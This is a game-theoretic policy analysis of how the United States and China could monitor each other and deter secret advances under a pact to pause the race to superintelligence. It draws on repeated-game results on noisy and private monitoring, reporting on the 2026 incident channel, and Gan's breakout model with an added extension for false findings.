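When the evidence points to one state, that state can compensate its rival instead of both racing. Compensation worth 1.56 in today's terms is just enough to deter cheating, because cheating raises the chance of having to pay by 45 percentage points. A compliant state pays after 5% of quarters and receives the same amount after 5% of quarters, so the payments cancel out and its average payoff returns to the full 2.5. Even an innocent state would pay, because a refusal would be easy to see and would lead to two quarters of racing, in which it would lose about 2.9.

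Real cartels have done this. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes how producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to hold a target price. When prices fell, the European firms blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but ADM's executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had a trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and firms that had sold more than their share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

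Compensation between AI powers is harder to arrange. It could be cash, chips or access to research, but giving a rival chips would strengthen its AI project. The accused might instead hold back for a quarter while its rival advanced alone. In the example, the accused then loses 1.9 and the rival gains 0.7, a joint loss of 1.2, compared with 3.0 when both race. But this penalty would let a competitor make a quarter's progress towards superintelligence, which the pact exists to prevent. Any compensation also gives the accuser a reason to raise false alarms, so someone else has to run the monitoring.

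Sabotage at least punishes only the suspect, but it destroys value without transferring any to the other side. Suppose an attack lowers the target's payoff by 1.56 and the attacker's by 0.6, the figure used earlier for an open cyberattack. Two compliant states that attacked each other after every false alarm would then average about 2.39. That is better than the 2.34 they could get at best from shared racing, but worse than the 2.5 from compensation. Sabotage also has an advantage over racing that is not counted in these payoffs, because it sets one project back instead of pushing both forward.

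The hard part is getting the attacker to attack. Returning to racing is each state's best reply when the other races, but a state that attacks a rival it knows to be innocent loses 0.6 and gains nothing. In theory, the states could fix this with a further threat that both will race for two quarters if the attack doesn't happen. The governments would have to treat attacks on compliant projects as routine and a failure to attack as a breach, and the target would have to accept its punishment without hitting back. It is hard to imagine either power agreeing to that, and MAIM includes no agreement under which they could.

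### Reviewing the evidence less often

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that quicker reactions can make cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect. It separates three changes that are equivalent only under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before information comes out.

Waiting before punishing can reduce the loss from false alarms. In a two-quarter review, an inspectorate keeps its findings sealed for two quarters and then announces them together, and the watcher punishes only if both quarters produced an alarm. A compliant state is punished with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. If it cheats in one of the two quarters, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. A single threat deters cheating in both quarters, so the loss from false alarms arises once per review instead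 of once per quarter. That would halve the loss and raise the watched state's average payoff from 2.42 to about 2.46.

However, the penalty has to be very large. Cheating once raises the risk of punishment by only 2.25 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 0.7/0.0225, or about 31. Permanent racing would lower the state's payoff by only about 28 at δ = 0.95, so the review fails there, though it works at δ = 0.96. Adding sabotage to permanent racing could also make up the shortfall, because sabotage can push a state's payoff below the 1.0 it could otherwise guarantee itself by racing. Longer reviews of the same kind aren't feasible, because a third quarter multiplies the required penalty by 20.

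Secrecy during the review is essential. A state that learned halfway through that no alarm had sounded in the first quarter could advance in the second without any risk. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that collusion breaks down in the same way among firms that see early results. In their model, two firms watch a price that moves continuously and noisily and depends only on their total output. If the firms can adjust quickly enough, they cannot sustain any collusion, even when they can tell at a glance from the price whether they are colluding.

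The same thing happens in the running example if evidence arrives as a steady noisy stream. In the table, the total evidence per quarter is the same as on the earlier ROC curve, and only how often the watcher reviews it changes. The assumptions are that the watched state can change course after each review, the watcher picks the best threshold, and an alarm means racing forever.

| Frequency of review | Best average payoff for the watched state |
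|---|---|
| Quarterly | 2.50 |
| Monthly | 2.46 |
| Weekly | 2.30 |
| Daily | 1.60 |
| Twice a day | 1.00 (no restraint) |

The gap of 1.645 standard deviations between the average scores of a restraining and an advancing state shrinks to 0.17 over a single day, so one bad day is almost no evidence of guilt. A watcher that judges each day separately must still punish often enough to deter, and nearly all of those punishments are mistakes. Compensation could avoid much of this waste if the evidence clearly identified the suspect, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that it cannot solve the problem for the firms in their model, whose only signal reflects the combined actions of both.

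How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of evidence. Power consumption and chip orders drift up and down like a market price. A defector's testimony or the discovery of an unlisted data centre comes suddenly, and reacting quickly to it does far less harm. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that players who act very frequently can still sustain limited cooperation if the events are bad news pointing to cheating, but not if the only events are good news pointing to compliance. A watcher could therefore respond at once to the discovery of an unlisted site but judge electricity figures only at set intervals.

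Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated market game with noisy prices and varied how long players had to wait before changing output. Reacting quickly should normally help players collude, but under noisy monitoring that benefit disappeared. Players in a market experiment are only loosely comparable to two governments, but the result shows that the effect occurs among real people, not just in models.

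Noise and impatience together limit cooperation. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) compares how heavily players discount the future with how easily the signals reveal cheating. If discounting is heavy relative to detectability, behaviour stays close to what a single round would produce, which in the example is mutual racing. If it is light, patient players can sustain cooperation and gain from it. With the likelihood ratio held at 10, a watched state with δ = 0.95 complies if d exceeds a by at least 2.6 percentage points. A less patient state, with δ = 0.8, complies only if the difference is at least 12 points.

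### A missed cheat must still be punishable

All these results assume that a state that cheats and escapes notice today can still be caught and punished tomorrow. At a 50% detection rate, a state that keeps advancing has a 50% chance of getting through one quarter unnoticed and a 6% chance of getting through four. Escaping notice hardly matters here, because each quarter of cheating earns 0.7 and then the state faces the same risk again. Similarly, a cartel member that oversells in March makes some extra money that month, but the other firms can still start a price war in April.

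A state that finishes building superintelligence may be beyond punishment. Gan makes this an explicit rule, under which a breakout that isn't answered in time ends the game. Punishment by racing can also be irreversible, even when nobody cheats. Firms can end a price war by going back to the old price, but two states that have raced for half a year cannot unlearn what they discovered, and one of them may already have won the race or lost control of its AI. If a missed advance can be final, a strict alarm threshold and a long sealed review become dangerous because both give a cheat more time to finish.

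## Checking whether deterrence survives private signals

Trigger strategies worked in the repeated game because both states saw every alarm, so each knew when the other was about to race. Spies rarely supply evidence that both sides can see, so each government usually has to guess what its rival has heard. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that every finding is true and public. Without that assumption, a threat can fail even if the evidence behind it is fairly good. The calculations below are new and combine Gan's payoffs with the assumed error rates and discount factor.

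### Why a secret alarm goes unanswered

Suppose each state gets its own private alarms about the other, with independent errors. Both follow a simple trigger strategy of holding back until they get an alarm, then racing for good. If both actually followed this strategy, it would deter racing from the start, because following it is worth an average of 1.58 a quarter and racing from the start is worth only 1.21. Now suppose the first state gets an alarm at the end of the first quarter. It can reason as follows.

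1. The rival's strategy is to restrain in the first quarter. If the first state believes that the rival is following this strategy, the alarm must be false. An alarm multiplies the odds of an advance by 10, but 10 times zero is still zero.
2. The rival doesn't know about the alarm. It will race next quarter only if it has had a false alarm of its own, which has a 5% chance.
3. The first state would believe exactly the same things if it had heard nothing. If restraint was its best choice without the alarm, restraint is still its best choice. Ignoring the alarm is worth about 1.55 a quarter, and acting on it about 1.20.
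4. The rival can follow this reasoning too. It expects no punishment for an advance in the first quarter, so it advances.

The single-quarter inspection game had much the same paradox, and repetition resolved it only because the alarms were public. If alarms were private, a state that punished anyway would look like a cheat to a rival that had not seen the alarm, and the rival might retaliate.

### Bringing back suspicion

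The economist Yuval Heller traces formal work on private monitoring to Sekiguchi (1997). In Sekiguchi's remedy, each state starts by secretly choosing at random between the trigger strategy and racing throughout. Each is then slightly unsure of the other, so an alarm might be correct. If a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has been racing all along, one alarm raises that to 53% and a second to 92%.

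In the running example, the watcher would need to be far more suspicious than that. By switching permanently to racing, it loses about 0.37 a quarter if the rival is still restraining itself, and gains only about 0.04 if the rival is racing. So it must be about 91% sure that the rival is racing before it joins in. A single alarm can make it that sure only if it already thought there was at least a 48% chance that the rival was racing, and two states that suspected each other that much would be unlikely to have a pact. The problem is worse for more patient states, which have more to lose by giving up on restraint.

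Sekiguchi gets close to full cooperation with very little suspicion, but only when signals are almost always right. Bhaskar and Obara (2002) developed the approach with strategies in which a player's next move depends only on how likely it thinks the other is to be cheating. These strategies also need very accurate signals, and a 50% detection rate is far too low.

Mailath and Morris (2002) consider signals that are nearly public, so a state that gets an alarm can be almost certain that its rival knows about it. They show that simple strategies can then survive, provided the incentives to follow them are strict and the strategies depend on only a limited number of recent periods. One such strategy is to race if there was an alarm in the last two quarters. Racing forever after the first alarm doesn't qualify, and two states could disagree indefinitely about whether that alarm happened.

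A rough calculation shows how public the alarm has to be. The earlier punishment was two quarters of racing, which can be considered one quarter at a time. In each quarter, a state that joins the punishment gains 0.4 if its rival is also punishing, and loses about 0.3 if the rival has not seen the alarm. It should join if it is at least 44% sure that the rival saw the alarm. But if the alarms are private and independent, it can be only 5% sure that the rival is about to race.

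Some evidence about AI projects may pass this test, since each side can roughly guess what the other's satellites photograph, and both can read the press. A report from an informant inside a laboratory fails it completely, and such reports may be the only evidence of a well-hidden project.

### A rule that works whatever the rival has seen

Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead designed strategies that leave each player indifferent between cooperating and cheating regardless of what the other has seen, so neither has to guess it. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) defines this kind of equilibrium, called *belief-free*, more generally as one in which each player's plan would still be optimal if that player learned the other's entire private history.

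In the running example, the rule has two modes, restraining and racing. A restraining state switches to racing with probability x after an alarm, and a racing state switches back with probability y after a quarter without one. Let V be a state's average payoff per quarter, starting from a quarter when its rival is restraining, and let U be the same average starting from a quarter when its rival is racing. With δ = 0.95, the current quarter gets 5% of the weight in each average and all later quarters together get 95%.

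If the rival is restraining, restraint and an advance must both be worth V:

V = 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × [V − 0.05x(V − U)]

V = 0.05 × 3.2 + 0.95 × [V − 0.5x(V − U)].

If the rival is racing, restraint and an advance must both be worth U:

U = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × [U + 0.95y(V − U)]

U = 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × [U + 0.5y(V − U)].

Subtracting one equation from the other in each pair and substituting back gives

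V = 2.5 − 0.05 × 0.7/0.45, or about 2.42

U = 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4/0.45, or about 1.44.

The gap of 0.98 between them then determines the probabilities x (about 8.4%) and y (about 4.8%). The payoff from restraint here is 2.42, the same as for a single watched state whose alarms were public, so secrecy doesn't lower it.

But the rule requires better evidence. It works only if a state is better off facing a restraining rival than a racing one (V > U), which for very patient states means

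1.9d − 2.2a > 0.4.

With d at 50%, the rule fails once the false-alarm rate exceeds 25%, compared with about 34% for public alarms. At δ = 0.95, it fails at about 23%, because even a guaranteed response to every alarm would be too weak.

It also fails if the detection rate is below 21%, even without false alarms. A state that has raced must be able to regain good standing by restraining itself, but its rival learns little from a quarter without an alarm if most advances don't trigger one. The strict test that did best with public alarms, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of only 7%, therefore doesn't work here.

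Other versions of the rule can give the same payoff but lead to quite different behaviour. The table compares the solution above with the most forgiving version available at δ = 0.95, assuming both states follow the rule and start by restraining.

| | Slow version | Forgiving version |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts racing after an alarm** | 8.4% | 88% |
| **Returns to restraint after a quiet quarter** | 4.8% | 100% |
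| **Returns to restraint after another alarm** | Never | 50% |
| **Average payoff, rival restraining (V)** | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| **Average payoff, rival racing (U)** | 1.44 | 2.33 |
| **Average time before a false alarm starts a race** | 30 years | 3 years |
| **Average time until both restrain again** | 10 years | 5 to 6 months |

### Could governments follow such a rule?

Ely and Välimäki show that very simple machines could carry out their strategies if they can randomise, but a cabinet might find it harder. In the slow version, a state that cheats for a whole year has an 84% chance of meeting no response, but the prospect of a race lasting about ten years restrains it. Few governments would believe that threat, and a ten-year race to superintelligence would probably end with a winner or a disaster. The forgiving version looks more like ordinary diplomacy, with a firm response to most alarms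 and a quick return to normal.

Both versions require a government to start racing in response to an alarm that it believes is false. It is willing to do so because it expects the same payoff from racing as from restraint, but deterrence is fragile if it depends on this exact equality. Each state has to set its probabilities to suit its rival's payoffs. If the rival gained slightly more than 0.7 by cheating, it would advance for as long as it expected restraint from the other state. If it gained slightly less, it would strictly prefer restraint and stop responding to its own alarms, so the other state could cheat freely.

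The response rate also has to match the rival's patience. The slow version needs a response to 10.2% of alarms if the rival's δ is 0.94, and to 6.6% if it is 0.96. No government can measure a rival's patience to the nearest hundredth. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* shows that if strategies must remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor, the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals is to play the one-round equilibrium every time. In the example, that means permanent racing. The standard is demanding, since real states might tolerate a slightly wrong rule, but the result is still the best reason to doubt that two governments could arrive at a belief-free rule without talking to each other.

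*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves a much more general result. Two patient players can sustain cooperation under almost any pattern of private signals, without communicating and without a public lottery, so secrecy doesn't rule out deterrence in principle. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, and the one by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin described earlier was for public signals.

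The theorem is much less informative about any particular rivalry. It applies as δ approaches 1, and 0.95 may not be close enough. It also requires each player's signal to take many different values, so it might not cover a watcher that reduced all its evidence to "alarm" or "no alarm", but might cover one that kept the full suspicion score. Finally, it shows only that suitable strategies exist. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, and two governments with no way to agree on a strategy could easily end up there. No strategy avoids the trade-off between noise and impatience described earlier, because Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that their limit on incentives holds for private signals as well as public ones.

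### Telling the rival what you saw

The obvious way to deal with private evidence is to share it. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) showed that patient players in repeated games can recover a great deal of cooperation when they can make public announcements about their private signals. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, finds that ordinary talk is enough even when lying carries no direct penalty. The main condition is that each possible action leaves a distinguishable pattern in the evidence. In the example, this requires only that d and a differ.

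The difficulty is getting states to tell the truth. Suppose both announce each quarter whether they have had an alarm, and any reported alarm leads to two quarters of racing. Reporting an alarm would lower the watcher's payoff by about 2.35, so it would keep quiet. If the accused instead paid the watcher compensation of 1.56, the watcher would report an alarm every quarter, whether or not it had one.

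One solution is for the accused state to pay a penalty that doesn't affect the watcher. It might pay 1.56 into a fund that benefits neither state, or destroy chips worth that much under supervision. The watcher then has no reason to lie, and each state's average payoff is again 2.42, but now neither state races. Delaying the announcements can reduce the loss further, for the same reason that a sealed review did.

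This also requires each state to be indifferent to whether its rival is penalized, which is a strong assumption between great powers. A government that wants its rival weakened gains from every penalty the rival suffers, so it would exaggerate its accusations. A third party with independent evidence would help, since the states could compare reports and discount accusations that nobody else supported.

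Even a truthful state may say nothing in order to protect its sources. If it reveals that it has read a message, the rival will change its codes, and if it describes a meeting, the rival may work out who informed. Suppose disclosure cuts the detection rate from 50% to 25% and leaves false alarms at 5%. The penalty needed to deter rises from 1.56 to 3.5, and the average payoff falls from 2.42 to about 2.33. A state that expected this might prefer to save its source for a more serious alarm.

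Governments can sometimes avoid this problem. A watcher that learned about a site from an informant could ask to inspect several sites, including that one, or point to a commercial satellite photograph of it. This loses some of the original evidence, but it gives both sides evidence that each knows the other has seen, which a trigger strategy requires.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a channel that could carry some of this information. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that US officials had already announced plans for an incident line.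 ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments agree on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though the US statement calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

Neither government has published the channel's rules. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

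Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests the governments could use it, for example, if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious one must be before they tell each other. Triolo also thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

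The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report no details. On 21 November, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on the 27th. Neither UDN's report nor VOA's, both from late November, mentions any alert passing through the channel.

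A channel for reporting incidents is quite different from the exchange of evidence in the theory, because its users would report on their own systems, whereas deterrence depends on what a state knows about its rival's. The channel could still help by clearing up false alarms. If a data centre's power use jumped because an AI agent had run out of control, its government could say so before the rival monitoring it drew a worse conclusion.

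The effect on deterrence depends on whether the watcher can check the explanation. Suppose checked explanations remove half of all false alarms and no true ones. The false-alarm rate falls to 2.5%, and the average payoff rises from 2.42 to 2.46. But if a cheat can explain away its alarms just as easily, the detection rate also halves. The likelihood ratio then stays at 10, the penalty needed to deter doubles, and the belief-free rule stops working at δ = 0.95. Explanations that nobody can check could therefore be worse for deterrence than no explanations.

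A watcher could also use the channel to tell its rival about an alarm. That would make the alarm public even if the rival admitted nothing, and both could then expect a response. This requires the channel to stay open when relations are bad. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The AI channel could also be suspended during a dispute, when an alarm would be most dangerous.

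### Private doubts about the stakes

So far, we have assumed that states know the payoffs but are unsure what their rivals are doing. States may also disagree about what peace is worth, for example because each has its own private estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be. *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) shows that even tiny private doubts of this kind can turn a stable peace into war.

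In their model, two states choose each period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and any attack ends the peace. Let P be the total value of lasting peace to a state. The state gets F if it attacks by surprise, W if both attack at once, and L if it suffers a surprise attack, with F > W > L. The *predatory* motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, F − P. The *preemptive* motive is the gain from attacking an opponent that is about to attack, W − L.

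If both sides know all the payoffs, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last when P is at least F. Now suppose that the value of peace varies and each side sees its own slightly inaccurate estimate before choosing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that when the two sides are alike, peace survives only if

P > F + (W − L).

This happens because the incentive to attack spreads from states with low estimates to states with higher ones. A state whose estimate of P is below F will attack even if it expects its rival to stay peaceful. A state whose estimate is slightly above F knows that its rival may have seen a slightly lower number and be about to attack, so it attacks too. That gives a state with a somewhat higher estimate reason to attack, and so on. The process stops at the estimate where a state would be indifferent between attacking and staying peaceful if it thought its rival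 equally likely to do either. More accurate estimates don't remove the problem, because each state still has to worry about what the other saw.

How much this matters for AI depends on how much a side loses by moving second. With Gan's payoffs and a return to permanent racing as the only penalty, lasting restraint is worth 2.5/0.05 = 50 in total. A surprise advance is worth 3.2 now and 1.0 in every later quarter, for a total of 22.2. Moving second instead of at the same time reduces a side's payoff by only 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. Restraint therefore has to be worth more than 22.2 + 0.4 = 22.6, and its value of 50 is well above that.

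Sabotage can change this, because a surprise attack might cripple a state's AI programme before it can respond. Suppose a surprise attack is worth F = 40, simultaneous attacks W = 20 and suffering a surprise attack L = 5 (the numbers are invented). If both sides know the payoffs, restraint worth 50 is safe, because 50 is more than 40. With private doubts, restraint has to be worth more than 40 + 20 − 5 = 55. Since 50 falls short, each state attacks for fear that the other will, even though neither has seen an alarm or done anything wrong.

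Better weapons may make the fear worse. If stronger cyberweapons cut the three totals to 36, 16 and −5, a surprise attack becomes less attractive, and states that knew the payoffs would be safer. But when states have private doubts, peace must be worth at least 57 to hold, up from 55, because suffering an attack is so much worse. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that moderately destructive weapons can be destabilising, while extremely destructive ones usually deter. Most of the sabotage considered under MAIM, short of all-out war, is probably closer to the moderately destructive kind.

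The same reasoning supports protecting AI projects. If secure backups raised the payoff of a state hit by a surprise attack from 5 to 15, peace would need to be worth only 45, and the states in the example would keep the peace. But backups also make it harder to deter a secret advance by threatening to destroy it, because a state cannot easily protect its project from attacks made out of fear without also protecting it from the sabotage threatened as a deterrent.

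Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by striking first, as long as it keeps enough weapons to seriously damage an attacker. If this also holds for AI, two programmes at the same level could be more dangerous than a clear leader and a follower that could still retaliate.

The model behind this result makes it easier for fear to undermine cooperation, because it assumes that the value of peace changes unpredictably every period. What the two sides learned last time therefore doesn't help them now. In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) find that when the situation is unknown but fixed, players can learn it from noisy private signals until it is practically common knowledge, and cooperate as well as if they had known it from the start.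 Chassang and Takahashi (2009) show that patient players can also protect cooperation against small doubts about payoffs, but they need evidence that identifies cheating more precisely than cooperation usually requires. Over years of talks, AI rivals might learn how much they both fear a catastrophe. They would find it harder to settle how large a lead would be decisive, since each new generation of models could change the answer.

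## Testing for breakouts that cannot be punished afterwards

A watcher that misses an advance can punish it the next quarter, as in the repeated games, only if the cheat has not already won. A *breakout* is a secret advance that gives the cheat a decisive lead, after which punishment is impossible. The watcher has to detect a breakout within the *response window*, which is the time between the start of the advance and the point when it is too late to respond.

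The running example's payoffs come from an agreement model that Gan designed to study this problem. In that model, a breakout leads to a restarted race, not sabotage, so the model doesn't test MAIM directly. But it does show how much time there is to respond to a breakout, and that limit applies to a saboteur too.

### Gan's agreement game

The game has a leader and a follower, which starts six months behind. It goes as follows.

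1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that monitors would make if one state were cheating.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both states race and get 1.0 each.
3. If it accepts, each state pays 27m for the monitoring.
4. Both states then choose, at the same time, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
5. If only one advances, a finding may arrive at a random moment within the response window of w months. Every finding is true and public. The other state can then restart its programme, which leaves both racing with 1.0 each.
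6. If no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other state gets 0.6. The game ends there.

The chance that a finding arrives in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

With a 12-month window, this requires m to be at least 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a continuing advance. Deterrence can work with such weak monitoring because a rival caught cheating loses much more than it hoped to gain.

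However, a pause is worth only 1.5 more to each state than a race, so each refuses an agreement that costs it more than 1.5. That caps m at 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month, which gives a 15% chance of detection per quarter. The running example's 50% would cost each state about 6.2, or four times what it gains by pausing. The monitoring cost of 27 and the payoffs are both illustrative, so this mostly shows that the two sets of assumptions describe very different monitoring systems.

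Together, the two limits give a critical window of about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout costs more than the states will pay. If it is longer, an agreement can work, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the states might end up racing.

Monitoring can also deter breakouts without being able to stop most of them. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both states spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, 51% of breakouts at the start would succeed. If a leadership tried anyway, because it misjudged the odds or valued dominance more than Gan's payoffs assume, it would probably succeed.

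### Why time runs out

For the leader, the response window is the time the follower would need to catch up while the leader stayed paused. The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up the leader's ideas. In Gan's scenario, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. It slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that was only six months ahead.

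The last stretch depends on the follower's own research, which needs computing power. Both states keep buying chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, their research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret advance that starts later begins from the same level of AI, but the follower has more chips by then and catches up faster.

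| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (m) | Payoff to each state after paying for it | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout leaves each state with a payoff below the 1.0 it would get from racing. Neither state has cheated, and an observer comparing their best AI systems would see the same gap as on the first day.

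A treaty with a fixed deadline for inspectors could fail to account for this. Suppose it requires them to find any violation within a year, which is fast enough at the start. If the follower cheats in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower caught up more than a month earlier.

The result assumes that overtaking is decisive, as Gan acknowledges. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months of the planned pause, the follower would pull ahead. But the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The shrinking window therefore matters if a state can exploit a temporary lead, for example by launching an attack while it lasts. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would gain nothing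 from a breakout.

### What changes the date

The table gives some of Gan's variations. Each row changes one thing in the main example, except the last two, which describe states with equal AI and equal computing power.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Cannot start |
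| **Restarting takes one month** | 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both states do the leader's level of safety research** | 25.5 |
| **The leader would win 55% of control in a race** | 10.8 |
| **The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and copies nothing** | Cannot start |
| **Equal states, and a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.4 |
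| **Equal states, and a 6-month lead is decisive** | Cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until the pause is so near its scheduled end that a breakout could no longer succeed before then. Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer, which gives each state more to lose by cheating and more to spend on monitoring.

Deterrence is harder between near-equal rivals. A follower that started six months behind but had the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between states with equally good AI, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so deterrence depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Inequality helps to keep the peace, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, but here it helps because the follower needs time to catch up.

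A lead in AI is less helpful if it also makes the leader more likely to win a race. If the leader expects a race to give it 55% of control instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage. The follower is then more tempted to break out, and the agreement fails eight months earlier.

All these dates assume that a state would restart its programme after a finding. Gan's payoffs use a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the simulation of AI development that produces the response window gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. At those risks the threat to restart isn't believable, for the reason given in the single-quarter game, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. But safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can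 then hold until month 10.4.

Gan also tries a much milder assumption, that a race carries a 28% risk. The threat of a race is then believable from the first day, but avoiding one is worth so little that the states will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. Such an agreement can therefore fail if a race is too dangerous for the threat to be believable, or if the risk is too small to justify the monitoring.

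### How Plan A compares

Gan offers the model as a test that any agreement like Plan A must pass. Plan A is the central proposal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

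The comparison is too harsh on Plan A in one respect. Gan's follower can use its growing stock of chips for a secret advance, whereas Plan A would put nearly all chips in data centres that both countries audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret programme running on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan adds that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the audits work, only the hidden chips count towards a breakout, and the time left to respond shrinks much more slowly.

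But a shortage of chips may not slow a rival that can copy the leader. The calibrated follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, yet it catches up in a year because most of its progress comes from the leader. Plan A would publish most AI research so that outsiders could check it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that secret projects could then use 38% of all progress, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. Catching up with a paused leader is also easier than reaching superintelligence, so Gan's figure of one year for the first does not directly contradict the project's figure of a decade for the second. Which figure matters again depends on whether a small lead is decisive.

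The same author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at around 20%. A co-author puts the chance that the deal will break down or seriously decay in the first ten years at about 50%. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that a model in which agreements end only through cheating leaves out the more likely cause.

### Adding false findings

Gan leaves false findings for later work. The new extension below uses Gan's payoffs, monitoring cost and response windows, and adds one assumption.

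Let φ be the chance that two states that are both complying face a false finding that restarts the race. Complying is then worth C with probability 1 − φ and R with probability φ, so its average value falls from C to

C′ = C − φ(C − R) = 2.5 − 1.5φ.

A false finding hurts the agreement in two ways. Since honesty is worth less, the temptation to cheat rises, and monitors must catch more cheats in time:

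1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − C′)/(T − R).

The states also have less to gain from the agreement, so they will pay for less monitoring:

m ≤ (C′ − R)/27.

Both effects lengthen the critical window. The table shows the results, with dates interpolated between the windows that Gan reports.

| Chance of a false restart (φ) | Share of breakouts that monitors must catch in time | Critical window (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
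|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 35% | 8.2 | About 13 |
| 10% | 39% | 9.8 | About 8 |
| 15% | 42% | 11.6 | About 1.5 |
| More than about 16% | More than 43% | More than 12 | Cannot start |

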